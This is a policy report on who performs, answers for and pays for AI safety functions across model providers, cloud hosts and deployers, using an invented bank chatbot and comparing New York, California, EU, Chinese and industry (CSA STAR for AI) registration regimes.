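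The terms have also changed quickly. In early June 2026, AWS described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review and no storage of prompts or replies. That same month, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Fable customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would store them for 30 days with human review. AWS's setup instructions confirmed that customers had to agree to share data with the model provider. By late 2026, AWS was doing the reviewing itself and no longer shared content with model providers, so a June entry that named Anthropic as the firm holding the logs would have been wrong within months.

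AWS's terms therefore state who performs the monitoring and who sees the logs, but they are less clear about who is accountable for it. AWS makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for what comes out. AWS carries out the review because of Anthropic's condition. Neither AWS document names a firm that is accountable if the review misses a scam, so an accurate entry would list AWS as the performer and "unknown" as the accountable party.

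### Testing the one-party rule

Some safety functions need two firms. Suppose a customer of the bank uses its chatbot to write scam messages and, as in the invented entries for the bank, the model provider monitors for misuse. The provider may recognise the scam because it has seen similar attempts through other companies' products, but it can't tell which customer is responsible. The bank can identify the customer and block their access, but it may never have seen this kind of scam.

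The one-party rule is hard to apply to the whole function because neither the bank nor the model provider controls all of it. The bank is the obvious candidate because it is closest to the customer, but it can't improve the provider's detection and may not know what that detection looks for. The provider can't close a bank customer's account without also cutting off everyone else who uses the chatbot.

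Splitting the function into three activities makes the rule work better. The provider flags the suspicious conversations, the provider tells the bank, and the bank finds and blocks the customer. Each activity then has one accountable party, much as in the coalition's prompt injection example.

The split can still hide a failure. The provider might send its warning to an old email address at the bank. It could report that it had flagged the scam and sent the warning, and the bank could report that it acts on every warning it receives. All three entries would look fine while the scam continued. This could happen under AWS's terms. AWS emails questions about possible misuse to the address on the customer's account and asks customers to keep that address current and monitored.

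There are two fairly cheap fixes. One is to count a warning as delivered only when the bank confirms receipt. The other is to add an end-to-end test, in which a tester poses as a scammer and the firms see whether anyone stops the tester. The bank could be accountable for arranging the test but not for how well the provider's detection works.

Even the coalition does not always name a single accountable party. Its framework grades AI agents by how independently they act, and at the two most independent levels the agent platform's supplier and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour. If a registry accepted only one name, firms would probably choose one arbitrarily. It would be better to accept "shared" in the accountable field, but only with a reference to the contract term that divides the work. Researchers could then count how often firms share accountability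 without having agreed how to divide the work.

AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* suggests another reason to split functions. AWS handles incidents in the Bedrock service itself, while customers share responsibility for the security of what they run on it. If both AWS and the bank wrote "incident response" in the function field, the registry would wrongly show a duplicate.

### Eight fields

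A minimal entry needs eight fields. The rules in the last column are there to make different firms fill them in alike.

| Field | What it records | Rule for filling it in |
|---|---|---|
| Function | One safety task | Choose from a fixed list that defines what each task examines, what it can do and when |
| Product and version | The chatbot and the model inside it | Give a version for each, and start a new entry when either changes |
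| Performer | Who does the work | Name a company, never a team or a role |
| Accountable party | Who answers for the work | Name one, or write "shared" and cite the contract term |
| Payer | Who finally covers the cost | Look past the first invoice |
| Evidence | A document or log showing that the work took place | Give its date and the version it covers |
| Dates | When the work started, ended and was last confirmed | Close old entries and keep them |
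| Link to outcomes | Test results, faults, fixes or incidents | Give a reference number, and leave the details to the linked record |

The form should also offer "none" and "unknown" as separate answers in the first four fields and the payer field, and reject blanks. A blank could mean that nobody performs the function, that the firm does not know who does, or that someone forgot to answer, and only the first is a gap in safety work.

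The evidence field needs some care because a genuine document can still prove little. The coalition's framework sorts evidence into policies, technical documents, operating logs, test results and outside certificates. A bank's policy of filtering replies is evidence of a plan. A log is better evidence that the filter ran, and a test result is better evidence that it worked.

Each firm would file entries for the functions it performs or is responsible for. The deployer would also list the functions it relies on other firms to perform, so some work on the bank's chatbot would appear twice, once from the bank and once from the firm doing it, and the registry could match the two entries. If the bank wrote that the model provider monitored for misuse but the provider had filed no such entry, at least one of them would be mistaken.

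A regulator could easily test the rules before launch. It could give ten banks the same contract and product description, ask each to fill in the form, and count how often they named the same performer and accountable party. Fields on which they often disagreed would need clearer definitions.

### The bank's chatbot filled in

The invented entries below cover five functions for release 3.2 of the bank's chatbot. In June 2026, the model provider replaced version 5.0 of the model with version 5.1, so the entries for the current product start then.

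| Function | Product and version | Performer | Accountable party | Payer | Evidence | Dates | Link to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Model 5.0 | Outside evaluator | Model provider | Model provider | Test report | November 2025 | One fault and its fix |
| Testing the chatbot's answers about loans | Chatbot 3.2, model 5.1 | None | Bank | None | None | None | None |
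| Filtering replies about scams | Chatbot 3.2, model 5.1 | Cloud provider | Bank | Bank, through its hosting fee | Filter log | From June 2026 | Count of blocked replies |
| Filtering replies about scams | Chatbot 3.2, model 5.1 | Bank | Bank | Bank | Filter log | From August 2026 | Count of blocked replies |
| Monitoring for misuse | Chatbot 3.2, model 5.1 | Model provider | Unknown | Model provider | Unknown to the bank | From June 2026 | Unknown to the bank |
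| Handling customer complaints | Chatbot 3.2, model 5.1 | Bank | Bank | Bank | Complaints log | From June 2026 | Refunds and corrected answers |

The clearest gap is in the second row. Nobody tests whether the chatbot gives good answers about loans, although the bank is accountable for it. The first row has a less obvious gap, visible only in the version field. The evaluator tested version 5.0 of the model, but the chatbot now runs on 5.1. The old results may still hold if the update was minor, but someone would have to check. The monitoring row still has no known accountable party.

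The two filtering rows show duplicate work, since the cloud provider and the bank both filter replies about scams. The bank pays for both filters, the provider's through its hosting fee and its own directly. The duplication could be wasteful, but the second filter might catch replies that the first one misses.

Readers can't tell which is true from the registry alone, but they can use it to find what to check. Suppose the bank ran 100 harmful replies through both filters. The cloud provider's filter blocked 80 and the bank's own filter blocked 70, including 65 that the provider's filter also blocked. The bank's filter would then have blocked five harmful replies that the provider's filter missed. The bank could weigh that benefit against the cost of its filter and the number of honest questions it wrongly refused.

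### Overlapping roles, open models and updates

The bank is both the application developer and the deployer, and other firms also have more than one role. The coalition's framework lists Google as a model provider, the owner of a cloud platform for AI and the seller of a finished chatbot. It also maps its roles to an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, under which an application developer counts as both a provider to its users and a customer of its suppliers. Asking a company to choose one role would lose this information. It is simpler to leave roles out of the form and let each entry show what the company does for that function.

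Open-weight models are harder to record. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download and run it. If the bank ran such a model on rented machines, the coalition's framework would make the bank responsible for all the safeguards and monitoring around it, but another table in the framework would still make the model provider accountable for the guardrails built into the model. That is reasonable for the work the developer did before publishing, but it doesn't help if the developer has since closed down or lost interest.

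An entry can use dates to separate the developer's role from the bank's. It would list the developer as the performer of the original safety training, with an end date, and the bank as the performer of anything that continues, such as monitoring. It might list "none" as the performer for fixing faults in the model itself. If the bank retrained the model, the registry would treat the result as a new version, because retraining could have weakened the original safeguards.

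Every firm should also check its entries when a new version of the model is released. The CSA's guidelines call for a bill of materials, a list of the software, data, models and services in an AI system with their version numbers. Firms should review it at least once a year or after significant changes. A yearly review alone would be too slow for a registry, given how often Bedrock's terms for Fable changed in 2026. The guidelines also recommend that contracts require providers to notify customers of updates that affect a model's performance. Without such a clause, the bank might not know that its chatbot had moved from 5.0 to 5.1.

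### Subcontractors and missing names

The performer field can be filled in only if it is possible to tell who does the work. Neumann and Singh point out that what counts as one component depends on the observer's position. A service that screens replies may look like a single tool from outside but consist of a model, several filters, a queue for human reviewers and settings for each customer. Different companies could run each part.

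Listing every subcontractor would make entries long and hard to keep up to date. A workable rule would be to name the company that does the main work and add a subcontractor only if the safety function would stop without it. The registry would therefore list a firm that supplies the only human reviewers, but not one that rents them office space. The accountable party would stay the same whoever did the work, so it could not remove its name from that field by subcontracting.

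Some products choose their suppliers as they run. Neumann and Singh give the example of an AI agent that selects a suitable outside service for a task. The bank could not name that service in advance, but it could list the services the agent may use or state that there is no list, which would also be useful to know.

Even a firm that knows who does what may have no standard way to record it. Banks have legal entity identifiers, 20-character codes that distinguish companies in financial markets, and a registry could ask every firm for one. Models and AI products have no equivalent in common use. AWS's Bedrock service lists Claude Fable 5 as "anthropic.claude-fable-5", and AWS's sample record for the model gives its owner as "system", which doesn't identify a company. Another cloud provider could list the same model under a different name.

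A registry could issue its own number for each model version and require every firm to use that number. For open-weight models, it could also record a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The bank could not compute a hash for a model it can only reach over the internet, so it would depend on the provider to report the right version.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would build such links into law. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register AI systems and data assets as "legal objects", each tied to one or more identified legal persons, such as companies. Registering each layer of the bank's chatbot this way would show which company holds the model, the hosting and the application. The paper argues that existing technical protocols can confirm that an AI agent exists and had permission to act, but not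 who bears legal responsibility for it.

AULA would also attach legal terms to each registered system in a form that software can check whenever the system acts. In principle, this could help with agents that choose their own suppliers, because software would check the terms when the agent chooses. This would also require far more new infrastructure than a form with eight fields, and the paper lists the registry's governance and empirical validation among its open questions. A safety registry could adopt AULA's link between a system and a legal person without the automatic checks, but it would still need a separate entry for each function.

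## What governments already require companies to file

New York, California, the European Union and China all require some AI companies to file or publish information about their models or products. None requires all eight fields or asks who paid for a particular safety measure. Unlike the two American states, China and the EU have rules that link an application's entry to the entry for its underlying technology.

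### New York's disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York State without a current disclosure statement on file. Large frontier developers are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue. This requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

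According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must give the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its large owners and three contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the preceding five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%, and many listed companies have no owner that large. A reader of the statement from the bank's model provider might learn a good deal about the provider's investors but not who tested its model.

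Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the filed information changes materially. That information describes the company, so a developer could replace its outside evaluator or hand its misuse monitoring to a cloud provider without having to update the statement.

A developer that fails to file, or does not correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, about 0.07% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million line. The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to submit a required document. The disclosure statement is arguably such a document, but a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not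 register, according to The Paypers, a payments industry news site.

The filing portal opened on 10 November 2026. Filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT wants large developers to register by 1 January. According to National Law Review, a developer sets up access, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits the statement.

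Outsiders cannot easily see the form because the portal is behind a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on a small blog. On 12 November, neither the law nor the state's announcement named any company that had registered. The news site Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to register, but the state has not published a list of the companies covered.

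It will have to publish a list of companies that have filed. The list must leave out contact details, and section 1428 does not require it to include ownership details either, so the public version could contain only company names. Customers could still use it to check whether their model provider had registered, much as the 2023 Carnegie proposal recommended.

The office could ask for more information without a new law. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". Section 1429, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could probably use these powers to ask who tests each model for dangerous abilities and who monitors it for misuse. The evaluator's identity would then be part of the filed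 information, so a developer would have to renew its statement if it changed evaluators and the change was material.

DIGIT may not have the staff to read the answers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on 21 September that the office had just made its first full-time appointment, seven weeks before the portal opened. A small team could handle entries from a few large developers but could not do much with entries from every business in the state that runs a chatbot.

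### Published safety reports in New York and California

Under New York law, each developer publishes the documents that describe its safety work on its own website, separately from the register. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, decides that a model is safe enough to release, protects unreleased models from theft and uses third parties to check its work. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

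Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. The basic report includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" and any other steps they took under the framework.

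The clause on evaluators comes closest to a performer field, but it leaves developers to decide much of the detail. One developer might write that outside experts tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. Another might name the evaluator and say that it had three weeks, had access to a version without safeguards, and was paid by the developer. Both would seem to meet the requirement. The second report would fill in the performer, the payer and part of the evidence, while a reader of the first would learn only that someone outside the company had tested the model for this risk.

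California's SB 53 has required much the same since January 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that the final New York law uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework and to state in their transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved.

California does not require companies to register, so when a company has no safety framework on its website, no state list shows whether it falls below the thresholds or has ignored the law. New York's list will identify the companies that file, but a company missing from it might be too small, might not operate in New York or might have failed to register.

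Both states also require large developers to file confidential summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to DIGIT in New York. DIGIT asks for them within 30 days of the end of each quarter, although a developer can agree a different schedule.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same offices, with a much shorter deadline in New York. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires the form to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The form doesn't require the developer to say which safeguard failed or which company was running that safeguard, though the developer could include this in the description.

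The public will see little of this material. California's statute, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. Each state will instead publish or produce a yearly report on incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The information in these reports will be anonymised and combined, so a registry could not attach it to an entry for one product.

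The largest gap is in the kind of harm these laws cover. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If nobody tests the bank's chatbot for bad advice about loans, neither law requires a company to disclose that.

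The New York definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. This sensibly limits a developer's liability, but it leaves out some risks that arise from how components interact. Another clause of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or company was responsible for an alleged harm. For instance, a developer could say that the bank had switched off a filter, and nothing filed under the Act would help the state check that claim.

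### Two levels of entries in the European database

The EU's AI Act bases its requirements on how a system is used as well as how powerful a model is. Article 49 requires the provider of most stand-alone high-risk systems to register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it to use. A "provider" is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A bank that built its own software for assessing loan applications would therefore be a provider, while one that bought the software would be a deployer.

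The entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. It also includes the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider takes responsibility for meeting the law's requirements. If an outside certification body had to assess the system, the entry gives that body's name and the certificate number. Readers can therefore tell fairly clearly who is accountable for the system as a whole, and who performed one kind of outside check.

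It does not list separate safety functions. A loan system's entry might show that the provider has declared the system compliant, but not who tests it for errors each month or who pays for the tests.

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must file their own entry. They give their name, the web address of the provider's entry for that system, and summaries of their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and, where relevant, data protection. If a city government bought a system to help decide who receives housing benefit, a reader could follow the link in the city's entry to the one filed by the company that made the system, and compare what each had declared. If the company recalled the system, the reader could find the public bodies that had registered its use.

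Private deployers generally do not have to register in the database. However, a bank that uses AI to assess creditworthiness must carry out a fundamental rights assessment and send the results to the national authority that supervises the market. The assessment must describe the bank's human oversight and what the bank will do if the risks materialise, including how it handles complaints. These are safety functions that the deployer performs, so this filing is closer to the function-level entries than anything in New York or California. But the bank writes the description before it first uses the system, and the public does not receive it.

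Most of the database is open to the public. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and systems used in critical infrastructure are registered nationally. The database is unlikely to be complete before December 2027 because the 2026 amendment, known as the Omnibus, postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems.

The Omnibus negotiations also covered what the database must include. Under the original Act, a provider that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, even though it falls in a listed area such as hiring or credit, must still register that decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed ending this duty. The member states wanted to keep it, and it appears to have survived. Without it, a missing entry could mean either that a system was exempt or that its provider had ignored the law.

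Separate rules apply to general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission must publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. The list would identify the models but would not have to describe anyone's safety work.

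The model provider also prepares more detailed documents for two audiences. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can request the technical documentation. For models with systemic risk, this includes evaluation results and a description of any internal or external red-team tests. Companies that build the model into their own systems receive separate documents on its intended tasks, technical limits, acceptable uses and training data.

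The bank would be in the second group if it built its chatbot itself. It should get enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits, but the required contents do not include the name of the firm that tested it. The AI Office could know that an outside evaluator had found a fault without the bank knowing, even though the bank has to decide whether to use the model for customer service.

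### Linking applications to models in China

China distinguishes more clearly than the other regimes between models and the applications that use them. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The filing includes a security assessment, which deals largely with illegal or politically sensitive content. The regulator publishes the names of filed services, the companies behind them and their filing numbers.

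A company whose application directly calls a filed model, for example through an API, can follow a lighter procedure and register the application with its provincial or city internet regulator. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and 105 applications registered with local regulators that year.

A notice the regulator issued in April 2024 also requires generative AI applications that are already online to display the name and filing number of the filed model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product page. An application can therefore carry the filing number of a model that has a different owner.

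Suppose a Chinese bank offered a public chatbot that used another company's filed model. The bank's product page would carry the model's filing number, which anyone could look up in the national list to find the company responsible for the model. If the regulator found that the model gave dangerous medical advice, it could look for every application that displayed the same number and tell the operators. In New York, DIGIT would have to ask the model's developer for a list of customers.

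An older Chinese register also records companies' roles. The rules on "deep synthesis", which covers generated text, images, sound and video, apply to companies that offer a service and to those that supply the technology for it. The regulator's published list of deep synthesis algorithms marks each filer as a service provider or a technical supporter. These labels are less specific than a field naming who performs each safety measure, since a technical supporter could be supplying the model, a voice generator or the whole application.

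The link between model and application is also weaker if the filing number stays the same when the model changes, because a chatbot could show the correct number while running a version that nobody tested. The number identifies the model's owner, but not the company that runs a filter, reviews suspicious conversations or pays for either. Adding a version number and the name of whoever performs each safety function would make the link much more informative, and the companies could keep most of the rest of the system as it is.

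American and European registries could adopt the basic idea cheaply. If a bank had to show the registry number of its chatbot's model on the help page, a fault report filed under that number could reach everyone who used the model.

### Cloud providers and deployers

The registration duty in New York's RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers, and a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model or starts training one. A cloud provider that only sells access to another company's model therefore doesn't have to register. This is true even though the provider seems to "deploy" the model, which the Act defines as making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software.

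The penalty provision in section 1428 could be read more broadly. It covers "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a required disclosure, and the Act never defines that kind of model. But the penalty applies only where section 1428 requires a disclosure, and it requires one only from the company that trained the model. A cloud provider with its own frontier model would have to register if it met the revenue threshold, but its statement would not describe the monitoring it does on other companies' models.

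The law is less clear about a company that retrains someone else's model. New York decides whether a model is a frontier model by counting the computing used for both the original training and later changes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a bank adapts it with another 10^21. The adapted model passes the threshold, but the bank has used only a hundred-thousandth of the required computing. Since the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that "the person has used", the bank is probably not one. National Law Review advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify models to examine the question closely. Buying an AI application does not make a business a developer.

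Deployers do have other duties in New York. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes a unit that the Attorney General announced on 17 November to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The law firm says companies using AI can also face action under data security and chatbot rules. Operators of some chatbots must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts in users. These laws require deployers to perform a safety function, but they do not create a central record of whether a deployer does so itself, relies on the model provider or pays another firm.

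EU financial regulation already provides a model for recording suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks must keep a register of their contracts for digital services and report it to their supervisors each year. The standard form covers suppliers, subcontractors that support a bank's most important functions, and annual contract costs. A bank's register might show which cloud provider hosts its chatbot and how much the contract costs, but it would not show whether that price included a scam filter or whether the filter worked.

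This is probably the closest existing government record to a registry of who pays for AI safety measures. It also shows that regulators can get deployers to name their suppliers, at least in a sector they already supervise closely.

### Legal and political limits on a wider duty

Extending New York's register to every cloud provider and deployer would almost certainly require new legislation. DIGIT can add questions for companies already covered, but its rules have to implement the Act, which places duties on frontier developers. The Act also focuses on catastrophic risk, so DIGIT could easily justify asking who monitors a model for help with weapons, but not who checks a chatbot's answers on mortgage rates.

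More modestly, DIGIT could ask each large developer which cloud providers offer its models and who monitors misuse on each service. A filing on Claude Fable 5, for example, could have recorded that AWS reviews suspicious traffic on Bedrock. The developer would know this if it had written the review into its terms. It might not know whether a bank had added another filter, so its answer would cover only the measures it knew about.

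The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, is another possible starting point because it already supervises many banks and insurers. It could try a small register of AI safety functions in those firms under its financial powers, since the RAISE Act does not cover them.

Politics has so far reduced the number of companies the law covers. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers by their spending on computing. It also covered some smaller models made by extracting abilities from a frontier model, if that work cost at least $5 million. The final law uses California's thresholds instead. But Governor Kathy Hochul has since said that she wants to build on it, and Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026)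 reports that her government is considering emergency shutdown mechanisms for advanced models. These would add to developers' duties but would not necessarily extend the law to other parts of the supply chain.

Federal policy is a larger uncertainty. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not itself override state law, and that doing so would take further action by agencies or courts. Congress could also replace state rules altogether. Crowell & Moring report that the incoming congressional majorities have promised federal action on AI. A federal law could just as well create a national register as prevent state ones.

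The First Amendment may also limit what a state can make companies report. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A safety registry that required a performer's name and the date of a test would be easier to defend than one that required a company to explain its views on harmful speech. Questions about chatbot filters can call for such explanations, so the wording of the function list could matter legally as well as practically.

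An extension would face fewer constitutional obstacles in the EU, but the Omnibus, which was meant to simplify the AI Act, suggests there is little support for more paperwork. It would be easier to win support for linking existing records than for a new form that everyone has to file. For example, a bank's supplier register and a loan system's entry in the EU database could refer to each other, even if different authorities held them.

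The table compares the regimes on the four questions for a registry. "Partly" means a filing can contain some of the answer but does not have to give it for each safety function.

| Regime | Who files or publishes | When | What the public sees | Performer | Accountable party | Payer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or after certain changes | List of companies that have filed | No | Developer only | No | No |
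| New York and California transparency reports | Frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | When they release or substantially modify a model | The report | Partly, for outside evaluators | Developer only | No | Partly, as summaries of assessments |
| New York and California confidential filings | Frontier developers for incidents, large ones for internal-use risks | After an incident, and normally every quarter | Anonymised yearly information on incidents | Not required | Developer only | No | Partly, for the gravest risks |
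| EU high-risk database | Providers, and public authorities that deploy systems | Before sale or use, with the main duties from December 2027 | Most entries | Partly, for certification bodies | Yes, for the whole system | No | Partly, through recalls and impact summaries |
| EU systemic-risk notification | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Within two weeks of meeting the test | A list that the Commission must publish | No | Model provider only | No | No |
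| EU documents for downstream firms | Providers of general-purpose models | Before other firms build on the model, with updates | Nothing, as a rule | No | Model provider only | No | Partly, through stated limits |
| EU banks' supplier register | Banks and other financial firms | Every year | Nothing | Partly, by naming suppliers | Bank | Contract cost only | No |
| Chinese model filing | Companies offering covered generative AI services | Before public launch | Service, company and filing number | No | Company that files | No | Acceptance of the filing |
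| Chinese application registration | Companies whose applications call a filed model | Before public launch | Application, with the model's name and filing number | No | Application company, with a link to the model's owner | No | No |

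## What industry registers and research indexes collect voluntarily

Companies also publish some safety information that no law requires, and researchers collect more from public documents. STAR for AI is an industry registry where suppliers post their own answers to questions about their security and safety controls. University researchers have compiled an index of AI agents, a scorecard of company promises and a map of the AI supply chain. All of these records have much better coverage of companies that sell AI than of companies that only use it.

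### From questionnaire to public listing

The Cloud Security Alliance, the non-profit behind the AI Controls Matrix, had run its STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) registry for cloud services for years before it added AI in October 2025. An opinion piece, Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), explains why suppliers take part. Without a shared registry, every customer sends every supplier its own security questions. A listed supplier can answer once and refer everyone to the result. If 50 banks each sent a chatbot supplier 320 questions, the supplier would have to write 16,000 answers, compared with 320 for a listing.

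The supplier answers yes/no questions about the matrix's controls, describes how its service implements them, and submits the questionnaire online. The public registry then shows the listing, its level and the submitted documents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

Customers should read those documents because a company can answer "yes" for a control it hasn't finished. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* allows this if the gaps are minor and the company documents them, with a plan and target date for fixing them.

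At Level 1, nobody outside the company has to check the answers. For $595, a company can have them scored by the alliance's Valid-AI-ted software and earn a badge if they pass. It gets up to ten attempts in a year, with detailed feedback. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the software checks for completeness, clarity and mature governance. A weak filter could therefore score better than a strong one if the company describes it more clearly.

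Level 2 adds an outside auditor. In November 2025, a company needed a passing questionnaire and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* now gives four starting points: ISO/IEC 42001, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, both standards together, or SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a supplier's controls. In each case, the auditor extends the existing work to cover the AI Controls Matrix.

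The 2025 announcement did not mention that extension, so an early Level 2 badge may mean that an auditor checked how the company manages AI while software scored its answers about specific controls. A newer badge should mean that an auditor looked at those controls too. Customers need to know a badge's date and route, as well as its level, to tell what the auditor checked.

### A restaurant ordering agent

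The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Reachly Agentic OS* (2026) covers software for running AI agents, deployed mainly as an agent that takes orders for fast-food restaurants. The software uses Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models and runs on Google Cloud. According to its description, it detects personal data, defends against prompt injection, keeps logs and can pass a conversation to a person. The listing is at Level 1, with a self-assessment dated 28 April 2026.

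This is a useful start for a registry of safety functions. It identifies the application developer, the cloud provider, two model providers and several of the functions. But it does not give either model's version or name the restaurants.

Suppose a customer asks whether a burger contains nuts and the agent isn't sure. Reachly can truthfully report that its software passes difficult conversations to a person. But the transfer helps only if the restaurant has someone available to answer, and the restaurant has not filed anything. Recording the safety function properly would require one entry for Reachly's transfer system and another for the restaurant's staff.

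The model provider's listing adds little. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry but no AI questionnaire. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, that standard shows that a management system exists, and the matrix adds specific controls. A reader therefore can't compare Reachly's answers on prompt injection with Anthropic's, even though both companies' work affects whether the ordering agent resists an attack.

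### Which companies have listings

The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* advertises more than 3,400 assessments, but that total covers the whole STAR programme, including ordinary cloud services. The alliance's programme pages give no separate figure for AI, and the only count found in a search is an old one for Level 2. Andesite (2026), a security software company, announced in January that it was the third company in the world to reach that level, after Microsoft and Zendesk.

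The table gives eight examples of companies in the registry.

| Company | Main role in the example | What it listed or achieved | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model provider | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | October 2025 |
| Sierra | Application developer | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | By October 2025 |
| OneShield | Application developer, for insurers | Level 1 | November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Cloud provider and application developer | Level 2 | November 2025 |
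| Zendesk | Application developer, for customer service | Level 2 | November 2025 |
| Andesite | Application developer, for security teams | Level 2 | January 2026 |
| Critical AI | Application developer, on Google Cloud | AI questionnaire | February 2026 |
| Reachly | Application developer, for restaurants and others | Level 1 | April 2026 |

These examples fit the incentive that Security Boulevard describes, though they are not a representative sample. Seven of the eight companies sell applications to other businesses, and those customers ask about security. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Critical AI* (2026), for instance, describes an Australian company that sells software as an online service.

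A bank could list its own chatbot in STAR, which accepts organisations that deploy AI in the services they offer. But it has little reason to, because its customers choose a bank for its fees and interest rates, and few will ever send it a security questionnaire. More publicity would not change that. Deployers would probably register only if the law required it or if a large customer, such as a government department, made a listing a condition of its contracts.

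Security Boulevard also points out that companies specializing in security tools for AI agents are notably absent. If the bank bought its scam filter from one of them, the registry could have entries for the model and cloud providers but none for the company that runs the filter.

The registry's scope is gradually widening. According to Security Boulevard, a non-profit that grew out of the alliance is writing controls for catastrophic risks, including limits on what an agent can do by itself and ways to contain it. It plans to test these controls with AI labs, businesses and cloud providers, and to publish registry entries by the end of 2027. These entries would be closer to safety functions than the general security controls in much of the matrix are.

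Suppliers can also display certificates from other organisations. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reported that companies certified under the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents can now add its mark to their listings. Each issuing body maintains its own certificate, so two marks on the same listing can go out of date at different times.

### How quickly a listing ages

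On 3 November 2025, OneShield filed its self-assessment for AI Hub, which helps insurers with policies and claims. Ten months later, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) still showed that filing. By then the alliance had released a new questionnaire, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), so the listed answers were to an older version of the questions.

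The listing clearly displays its date, and companies have to renew entries that are about to expire. A customer can see how old the answers are, but not whether the product has changed since. If OneShield had switched models in March 2026, its November answers about model testing could have stayed online until the next renewal.

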